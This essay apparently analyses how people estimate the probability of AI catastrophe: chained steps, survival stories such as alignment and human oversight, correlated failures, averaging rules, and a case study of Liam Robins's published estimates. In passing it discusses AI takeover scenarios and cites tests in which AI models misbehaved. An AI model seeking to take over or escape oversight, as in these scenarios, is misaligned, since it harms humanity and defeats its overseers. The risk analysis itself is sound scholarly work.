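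Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each of the two approaches fails 90% of the time; otherwise, each fails 4% of the time. Each then has about a 30% chance of failing overall, as in Adelstein's estimate. But the chance that both fail is about 24%, while multiplying 30% by 30% gives 9%. This change alone raises his 2.6% to about 7%.

Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, one rogue system could threaten everyone even if most systems were safe, or competition could gradually push humans out of power. Adelstein does estimate the risk from misuse separately, at about 8%. Adding this to the 2.6% he gets from the five stages gives a total AI risk of around 10%, about four times the five-stage figure.

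Multiplication can just as easily exaggerate the danger. Harms imagines someone who thinks humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century, and who gives each year a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of survival. Those yearly risks compound to a 63% risk of doom over the century. The total is alarming, even though nobody choosing 99% for 2093 knows anything in particular about that year.

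### Starting from disaster

Most calculations start from the assumption that humanity will survive unless something goes wrong. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) instead suppose that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might save it, as Vredenburgh describes it in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Optimists therefore have to explain how humanity survives, and can't simply call stories of disaster speculative.

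Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They describe four ways to survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
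- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Each way to survive has its own difficulty. Rapid progress and heavy investment are evidence against a technical plateau, and a ban would need worldwide agreement among countries that all want the benefits of AI. AI's goals may conflict with people's because AI and people both need resources and because people plan to keep AI under control. Oversight would have to become more reliable as systems grew more powerful.

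Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the risk is the product of their four chances of failure. The table shows the chance of *success* that five imaginary forecasters give each story, assuming the stories above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
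| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The strong optimist's estimate matches the 0.01% attributed to LeCun. To reach it, a forecaster must be 90% confident that oversight would work even if AI is extremely powerful, nobody has banned it and its goals are destructive. Cappelen and colleagues think that much confidence is inappropriate, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%." They add that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance can keep the risk below 5% only by giving alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of saving humanity if both plateaus fail.

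Their paper contains two small errors of calculation, which Ord and colleagues distinguish from errors of theory, but neither affects its conclusion. For a forecaster who gives each story between 5% and 25%, they put the risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316. They also write that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio of their chances of destruction. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

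### Missing routes and linked steps

The philosopher Leonard Dung explains that a chain of steps toward disaster tends to underestimate the risk because it leaves out other disasters, while a list of survival stories tends to overestimate it because it leaves out other ways to survive. His example of a missing way to survive is a world with many misaligned superintelligences, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. People survive in that world even though AI is extremely powerful and they aren't overseeing it.

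Dung doesn't think adding a fifth story called "anything else" would help, because nobody has a basis for giving it a number, as Grossi found with his catch-all safeguard. Dung suggests using chains of disaster for a lower bound and survival stories for an upper bound. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, they have made a mistake. A forecaster can't consistently accept both Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 and the strong optimist's 0.01% over thousands of years, unless the gap arises because the two estimates define catastrophe differently. The bounds hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right.

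In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. But they doubt that the missing stories matter much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but they think it would be strange if the friend stayed home for a reason that wasn't on it.

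The comparison is too generous, because people have seen guests miss parties but have never seen a civilization survive superintelligence. An upper bound of 6.25% also can't establish that the risk is at least 5%, since the true risk might be anywhere below that bound. For example, Grossi's catch-all safeguard halved the same figure.

Although missing routes bias the two methods in opposite directions, ignoring links between steps makes both underestimate the danger. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless about AI, and that each of the four ways to survive has an 80% chance of working in a careful world and a 20% chance in a reckless one. Each has a 50% chance overall, so someone who treated them as independent would put the risk at 6.25%. The correct risk is

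0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 20.6%.

Each failure makes it more likely that the world is reckless. The chance of failure is 50% for the first story, but rises to 68%, 76% and 79% for the next three. Cappelen and colleagues ask for probabilities that take earlier failures into account, so their formula allows for this increase. People make the mistake when they enter 50% for all four stories without imagining how bad things would look by the fourth.

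Links between steps have the opposite effect when every step is a condition for survival. Treating the hundred years in Harms's estimate as independent makes the total risk too high, as it does with Yampolskiy's yearly risks.

| What the steps are | Adding more steps at middling probabilities | Ignoring links between steps | Leaving something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things that must all happen for disaster | Lowers the estimate | Estimate too low | Misses other disasters, so too low |
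| Ways to survive that must all fail | Lowers the estimate | Estimate too low | Misses other ways to survive, so too high |
| Dangers that humanity must survive every time | Raises the estimate | Estimate too high | Misses a lasting end to the danger, so too high |

### Varying the inputs

The calculations so far use a single number for each step. In a 2022 essay, Bates examined what happens when those numbers are uncertain, and his best estimate was about 1.6%. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the risk at 15% and would have counted a figure below 7% as a major change.

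Bates started from Carlsmith's chain but dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that advanced AI would arrive, and excluded cases in which people deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe. He asked 42 readers of blogs and forums that discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. A computer then combined their answers 5,000 times, each time multiplying one person's answer for the first step by another's for the second, and so on. Just over half of the results were below 3%, but a few were very high.

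He explains that estimates pile up at the low end because one low probability can make the product very small, and a high probability at another step can't make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%. Even if the sixth step is certain, the product stays at 1.3%, whereas six steps at 60% would give 4.7%.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that the overall risk is lower than people thought. Suppose disaster requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, which is the pattern Bates found. But their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same result as giving each step a single probability of 50%. In general, if the inputs vary independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means.

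The mean rises to 41% if the two steps are always both low or both high, and falls to 9% if one is always low when the other is high. Uncertainty about the inputs can therefore raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bates's 1.6% comes instead from log-odds averaging, also called the geometric mean of the odds. This method would turn the 25% in the two-step example into about 12.5%. The arithmetic mean of his 5,000 results was 9.6%, which wouldn't have counted as a major change under the contest's rules.

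### Which average to use

A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation objected that the geometric mean of odds doesn't give fair betting odds, using an example with coins. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two other coins to toss. One lands heads half the time and the other lands heads once in a million tosses. If this is repeated many times, about 25% of the second tosses will be heads, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.1%, and anyone who accepted bets at those odds would soon be ruined.

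Bates's results show the same problem as the coin example. They imply a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Even if the risk in every other world were zero, the overall risk would be at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.66%. His headline figure of 1.6% is below this floor, which comes from the formula for model error with ε = 7.6% and q = 35%.

Other commenters defended his average for combining the opinions of equally informed forecasters, citing two large comparisons in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. But the forecaster they relied on recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true. That recommendation applies here, because alignment can't be both easy and nearly impossible.

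Another commenter questioned mixing different people's answers. Suppose Aida gives each of six steps 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's overall estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is about 94%. If they are equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. Picking each step's probability at random from Aida's or Bjorn's answers creates worlds in which Aida is right about some steps and Bjorn about the rest, and the mean falls to 2.6%. The geometric mean of the odds from their two overall estimates gives 0.4%. If Aida and Bjorn disagree because one of them misunderstands AI, the person who is right about the first step is probably right about the others too, and most of the mixed worlds are unrealistic.

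Bates replied that 0.4% seemed the better summary, because the arithmetic mean would be nearly the same if Aida's estimate were 1% instead of one in a million. That is true, but averages of probabilities should work this way. If there is an even chance that Bjorn is right, raising Aida's estimate from one in a million to 1% raises the total risk by only half a percentage point.

He also checked how much the mixing mattered by multiplying each respondent's own answers together.

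| | Geometric mean of the odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The same survey supports figures from 1.6% to 17.3%. Missing answers affect the comparison slightly, but most of the difference between the rows presumably comes from people who are optimistic or pessimistic about several steps at once. Bates estimated that the mixing might have roughly halved his result, which he considered too large an effect to ignore but not large enough to invalidate the method.

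He said he only weakly preferred the geometric mean of the odds as the average. He mainly argued that people should look at the whole distribution and stop relying on summary figures. This is reasonable advice for research planners, who may want to find out whether we live in one of the safer worlds or one of the very dangerous ones. But the contest asked for a probability, and a fund deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the arithmetic mean, because expected losses depend on it.

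### Doubt about the chain itself

All 5,000 of Bates's results depend on the structure of one chain, as he warned. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the structure is wrong, and that the Future Fund's 15% is a fair estimate if it is. Bates's 1.6% then nearly doubles to 2.9%, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 9.6% to about 10.1%.

Bates searched for other models of AI risk and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews with different numbers for its steps. As a basic test, he merged some of the steps, which produced fewer very safe worlds but hardly changed his headline figure. Merging steps doesn't add any routes to disaster, so the test addresses only part of the uncertainty about the model's structure. He left a fuller study of other structures for later work.

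He also acknowledged an important weakness in the chain, which treats AI as if people would build only one dangerous system. If they contain the first one, they may still have to contain the next. With five such systems, each posing an independent 1.6% risk, the total risk would be nearly 8%. The risks probably wouldn't be independent, since whatever method contained the first system might also work on the others, but the total could easily be several times the estimate for a single system.

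A tree is one alternative to a chain. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project, divides the future into mutually exclusive scenarios and gives each a likelihood and a chance of doom. The total risk is found by multiplying these two numbers for each scenario and adding the results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a single AI dominates the world, with a 40% risk of doom; a 50% chance that many AIs share power, with a 10% risk; and a 30% chance that neither happens, with a 1% risk. The total is 13.3%. If the first scenario turned out to be impossible and its 20% went to the second, the total would still be 7.3%, whereas one impossible step reduces a chain to zero.

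Splitting a branch of a tree doesn't automatically lower the total, whereas adding a step to a chain often does. People can still forget a branch or choose bad numbers, though. The project's other post, *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes a tool that calculates how strongly each number affects the total. In Carlsmith's chain, the result is most sensitive to the low numbers. Raising one of his 40% premises to 50% adds about 1.3 percentage points, while raising his 80% premise to 90% adds about 0.6.

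Doubt about a chain's inputs can raise or lower an estimate, depending on how the inputs vary together and which average the forecaster uses. Doubt about the chain's structure moves the estimate toward the values that other reasonable structures give. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that Adelstein's chain has the wrong structure, and thinks other models would then put the risk of misalignment at 20%, Adelstein's 2.6% rises to about 6%. The same doubt about Harms's hundred dangerous years lowers the 63% to about 55%.

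## Robins: one forecaster corrects his estimate twice

Liam Robins has twice published his model's estimate of AI doom alongside one corrected for the chance that he is wrong. In June 2025, when he was a mathematics student at George Washington University, his model gave about 37.5% and his corrected estimate was 3.38%. In August 2026, the figures were 42.22% and 17.42%. The model's estimate changed little, so almost all of the fivefold rise in his corrected estimate came from a change in how he made the correction.

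Robins built his model from a list by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira collected eleven claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom. He called the list the Doom Train because people can get off at any stop. Robins merged two of the claims and gave no number to the last claim, that expecting doom is bad reasoning.

| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
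|---|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People will spot a misaligned AI and stop it | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Aligning a superintelligence is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% | 20% |
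| Once people solve that, they will enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Model's own estimate** | **30.63%** | **37.5%** | **42.22%** |
| **Corrected estimate** | **2.76%** | **3.38%** | **17.42%** |

The two columns for 2025 show two versions of the same post, which have different headline figures. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) first gave a 40% chance that AI would be aligned with human interests without any special effort. He cut this to 15% after reading research from Anthropic in which AI models misbehaved in tests. The cut halved his probability that AI won't try to conquer the universe. He updated the headline figure to 3.38% on his own blog, but the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum kept 2.76%. Both versions include the cut from 40% to 15%.

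### Three factors that were not Bayes factors

In 2025, Robins thought his model left out three reasons for optimism, and he gave each a "Bayes factor." Past predictions of doom had failed (0.75), superforecasters gave very low estimates (0.2), and AI developers and senior officials didn't seem worried (0.6). The product of these factors is 0.09, and multiplying 37.5% by 0.09 gives 3.38%.

A Bayes factor measures how much more likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. It should be multiplied by the odds of the hypothesis, but Robins multiplied it by the probability. An estimate of 37.5% has odds of 0.6, and multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of about 5.1%. His method cut the odds about 17-fold, although the factors he chose justified only an 11-fold cut.

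The slip makes a modest difference at 37.5% but a large one at higher estimates. If his model had given 99.9%, Bayes' theorem would have reduced it to 98.9%, while his method would have reduced it to 9.0%. A commenter named Jason noticed that the factors limited the result to between 0% and 9%, whatever the model gave. He thought they largely determined the outcome, and that readers without time for the whole 24-minute post needed to know that.

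Multiplying a probability by 0.09 is the same as setting ε to 91% and q to zero in the formula for model error, (1 − ε)p + εq. In effect, Robins treated his model as 91% likely to be wrong, and catastrophe as impossible if the model was wrong. A correction like this can only lower an estimate. It would have turned an optimist's 0.01% into 0.0009%, even though doubt about an estimate that low should normally raise it.

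The factors themselves were also flawed. Shapira, who debated Robins on his podcast that summer in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, asked him to compare a world where humanity dies out in 2027 with one where it doesn't. People in both worlds would look back from 2026 and see that humanity had always survived, so past survival favors neither hypothesis and its factor should be 1. Robins conceded that this part was "not properly Bayesian reasoning," but he still wanted to count it somewhere and raised the factor only from 0.75 to 0.8.

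The factor for calm insiders had a different weakness. If their silence is evidence of safety, their alarm must be evidence of danger. Suppose insiders would stay quiet 75% of the time if AI were safe and 45% of the time if it were going to cause doom. Silence then has a factor of 45/75, or 0.6, and alarm has a factor of 55/25, or 2.2. By August 2026 insiders were no longer silent, as the AI employees' appeal for government help in slowing down had shown. Robins dropped the factor, which is the same as setting it to 1. Anyone who had believed 0.6 was right for silence should have gone above 1, but Robins could defend his choice because he had also decided that the earlier silence meant little. People in these jobs may see a risk and go ahead anyway, or fear for their careers if they mention it.

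Multiplying the three factors also assumes that they are independent. Superforecasters presumably know that past predictions of doom have failed and that AI companies are pressing ahead, so their low estimates already reflect some of what the other two factors were meant to add. Shapira told Robins that the choice of factors was open-ended too, and offered Earth's record of mass extinctions as one that would push the other way. He suggested putting every consideration into the model instead of keeping a separate list. Robins replied that someone who has reasoned their way into believing vaccines are evil needs some way to take account of the experts who disagree. Robins is right, but that person can give the experts' estimate some weight without treating their opinion as a measurement with a known likelihood.

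### A correction that lands on the expected answer

Before he wrote the first post, Robins believed the risk was between 1% and 5%. His calculation produced 2.76%, near the middle of that range, and he told readers to be wary of anyone who makes long arguments for what they already believed. In the debate, Shapira asked him to set the mathematics aside and answer from intuition, and he answered 3%.

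Jason suspected that Robins would have chosen larger or smaller factors if his model had produced a different figure. Robins told Shapira that he had been thinking along these lines all along, and that this was why his intuitive estimate was 3%. Nobody else can settle which explanation is right, and perhaps Robins can't either. In his 2026 post, though, he recalls that the model's figure "seemed far too high for me" and gives this as the reason he reduced it.

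There is some evidence in his favor. When his model's estimate rose from 30.63% to 37.5%, he left the factors alone and let his final estimate rise too. During the debate he weakened all three factors in response to arguments, to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. That brought the result to about 8%, which he was willing to publish even though his gut feeling was still only about 5%.

A forecaster can guard against this problem by fixing the size of the correction before running the model, or by asking what the same correction would do to a very different result. If Robins's model had given 3%, his three reasons for optimism would have applied equally well, and his method would have produced 0.27%. If he had found that figure implausible, he would have learned that he was choosing the factors to reach a particular answer.

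### Sixty percent on the superforecasters

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins calls his earlier approach completely wrong. He drops two of the factors and keeps only the superforecasters, now as an estimate to average with his own. He gives 60% weight to their median of 0.88% and 40% to his model:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

The arithmetic is right, and the method is the model-error formula with ε = 60% and q = 0.88%. Robins says he gave the superforecasters a weight of 80% last year. He must be reading the old factor of 0.2 as that weight, which is fair, because multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as averaging it with zero, with 80% of the weight on zero.

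His new model with the 2025 factors would have given 3.8%, and his old model with the new method would have given 15.5%. So about two of the fourteen percentage points by which his estimate rose came from new evidence about AI, and the other twelve came from the new method. To get his original 3.38% by averaging 37.5% with the superforecasters' 0.88%, he would have had to give the superforecasters about 93% of the weight.

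The superforecasters' number contributes only half a percentage point to the 17.42%. The rest is 40% of Robins's own estimate, so the result depends heavily on how much weight he gives the superforecasters. If he gave them 80%, his result would be 9.1%, and if he gave them 40%, it would be 25.7%. He calls the 60% weight he chose "largely arbitrary" and says his error bars are wide, so the two decimal places shouldn't be taken seriously.

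He gives reasons for moving the weight in that direction. Superforecasters earn their reputations on questions that repeat and resolve soon, and they had badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. But 40% is a lot of confidence in his own model, parts of which he described as "vibes". This split also assumes that his model is right if the superforecasters are wrong. If he had given the superforecasters the same 60%, his own model 20%, and theaggregate possibility that both are wrong 20%, with a 10% risk in that case, his estimate would be about 11%.

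### Two ways to average

Robins mentions that he could have adjusted his estimate logarithmically. At the same weights, log-odds averaging gives a very different result. The odds are about 0.73 for 42.22% and 0.0089 for 0.88%, and the weights become exponents:

0.73^0.4 × 0.0089^0.6 ≈ 0.052.

Odds of 0.052 equal a probability of 4.9%, less than a third of what he published. As in the researcher survey, numbers near zero affect a log-odds average much more than a linear one. On the log-odds scale, 0.88% and 0.0088% are as far apart as 50% and 99%. If the superforecasters had said 0.0088%, Robins's linear average would have fallen from 17.4% to 16.9%, and the log-odds average from 4.9% to 0.3%.

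*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give estimates of 1% and 10%, and a listener who has no idea which to trust. Linear averaging gives 5.5% and log-odds averaging gives 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other wrong, the listener should use 5.5%, as in the coin example that a commenter used against Bates.

Log-odds averaging makes more sense when an extreme number shows that its author has strong evidence. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider with private information gives it either one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The linear average is about 5% in both cases, so it barely reflects which answer the insider gave. The log-odds average is about 1% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. But an extreme number may also come from someone who forgot to allow for mistakes, and it then pulls the log-odds average too far toward the extreme.

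Another attraction of log-odds averaging is that the order of operations doesn't matter. Suppose Robins learns something three times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. He gets 13.5% whether he updates both estimates and then averages them or averages first and then updates the result. With linear averaging and fixed weights, he gets 29.0% if he updates first and 38.8% if he averages first. Linear averaging is consistent if he also updates the weights, since evidence about the world is also evidence about whose model is right. His own model made the new evidence more likely than the superforecasters' did, so its weight should rise from 40% to about 55%, and both orders then give 38.8%.

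Robins's account of his situation fits the linear rule better, because he doubts which of two models is sound. If the superforecasters are well calibrated, he writes, he should defer to them almost completely, and if they are biased to neglect AI risk, he should be much more hesitant. But he didn't choose the rule for this reason. He wished there were an established procedure, talked it over with the AI model Claude, and concluded that the choice was mostly a matter of judgment.

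### Averaging answers to different questions

The superforecasters and Robins estimated different things. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the superforecasters about AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity. Robins says that doom can mean human extinction or a broader range of outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, and doesn't choose between the two definitions.

His numbers show that he is using something like the broader meaning. The main route to doom in his 2026 model runs through every claim that would have to fail for a misaligned AI to take over:

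0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.99 = 32.9%.

This leaves 9.3 of his 42.22 percentage points, which correspond to the 20% chance he gives to things going badly even if AI is well behaved, for instance because its owners become tyrants or rival systems go to war. Some of those futures would kill a tenth of humanity and others would kill hardly anyone. Robins correctly describes the superforecasters' question as a weaker condition than extinction, but it isn't weaker than doom as his model counts it. If none of the 9.3 points met the institute's definition, he should have averaged 32.9% with 0.88%, for a result of about 13.7%.

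The dates don't match either. The 2025 post was about doom by 2040. The 2026 post gives no deadline in its headline, but compares the model with the superforecasters' figure for 2050. If Robins had used another of the superforecasters' deadlines, the log-odds average would have changed, but the linear average would have stayed almost the same.

| Superforecasters' figure | Linear average with 42.22% | Log-odds average with 42.22% |
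|---|---|---|
| 0.1% by 2030 | 16.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.88% by 2050 | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 2.4% by 2100 | 18.3% | 8.7% |

The mismatch was worse in 2025, when Robins took the superforecasters' view to be 0.12%. That number comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study of 22 people the institute chose because they disagreed. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Robins wrote that nearly all the superforecasters had turned out to be skeptics. As a commenter pointed out, the institute had sought out skeptics for the study, so the result is weak evidence of what superforecasters in general think.

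Peter Wildeford, who took part in the study, added that many of the skeptics expected AI to matter enormously but didn't think it would kill everyone. His own estimate was 20% to 30% for doom and below 5% for extinction. Another commenter looked up the definition and found that it also covered a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or world output below $1 trillion, for a million years, but excluded a future in which billions of people live on without any say in it. A reader of Robins's blog noted that when the study asked about bad outcomes from AI over a longer period, the next thousand years, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Those outcomes needn't amount to doom, but the gap between the groups was much smaller than the one between 0.12% and 20%.

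In 2026, Robins switched to the median of a larger panel, replacing a group selected for its skepticism with a more representative one. This improved his correction more than the change from multiplying to averaging alone would have, because a better rule can't fix a fallback probability that was estimated for a different question.

### Who gains from a discount

Robins publishes his model's estimate next to the corrected one, so readers can apply their own weight. Someone who saw only the corrected 17.42%, mistook it for a model's output and gave the superforecasters' estimate another 60% weight would count the same doubt twice and end up at 7.5%.

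Routinely discounting experts' estimates may also change the estimates they give. A commenter on Nuño Sempere's skeptical post described reading AI experts with high estimates, finding their arguments fairly persuasive, and then marking everything down to about 5%. The commenter worried that this rewards experts for stating more and more extreme probabilities, because a higher starting figure leaves the listener, after the discount, closer to what the expert believes.

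How well exaggeration works depends on the averaging rule. Suppose a listener starts at 1% and gives a worried researcher 10% of the weight.

| Researcher says | Listener's linear average | Listener's log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| 99.999999% | 10.9% | 9.2% |

A researcher who believes 50% can almost double a linear listener's estimate by saying 99%, but adding more nines barely raises it further. With a log-odds listener, each extra nine raises the odds by about a quarter, without limit. Optimists can likewise keep lowering a log-odds average by adding zeros after the decimal point.

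Another commenter replied that the incentive could exist but that he didn't see it having an effect in practice. He suspected instead that people say 5% when they mean they can't rule something out, and asked why the figure wasn't one in a thousand. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that this incentive leads experts to inflate their numbers. Discounting estimates more heavily in case they are exaggerated would also be unfair to researchers who report what they believe.

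A model is harder to exaggerate than a single number because people can challenge each inflated input directly. In 2025, Robins gave a 30% chance that intelligence yields moral goodness. Shapira objected that some psychopaths are highly intelligent, and Robins said he could be talked down to 20% or even 15%, though he first wanted to hear from someone on the other side. He published an estimate of 15% in 2026.
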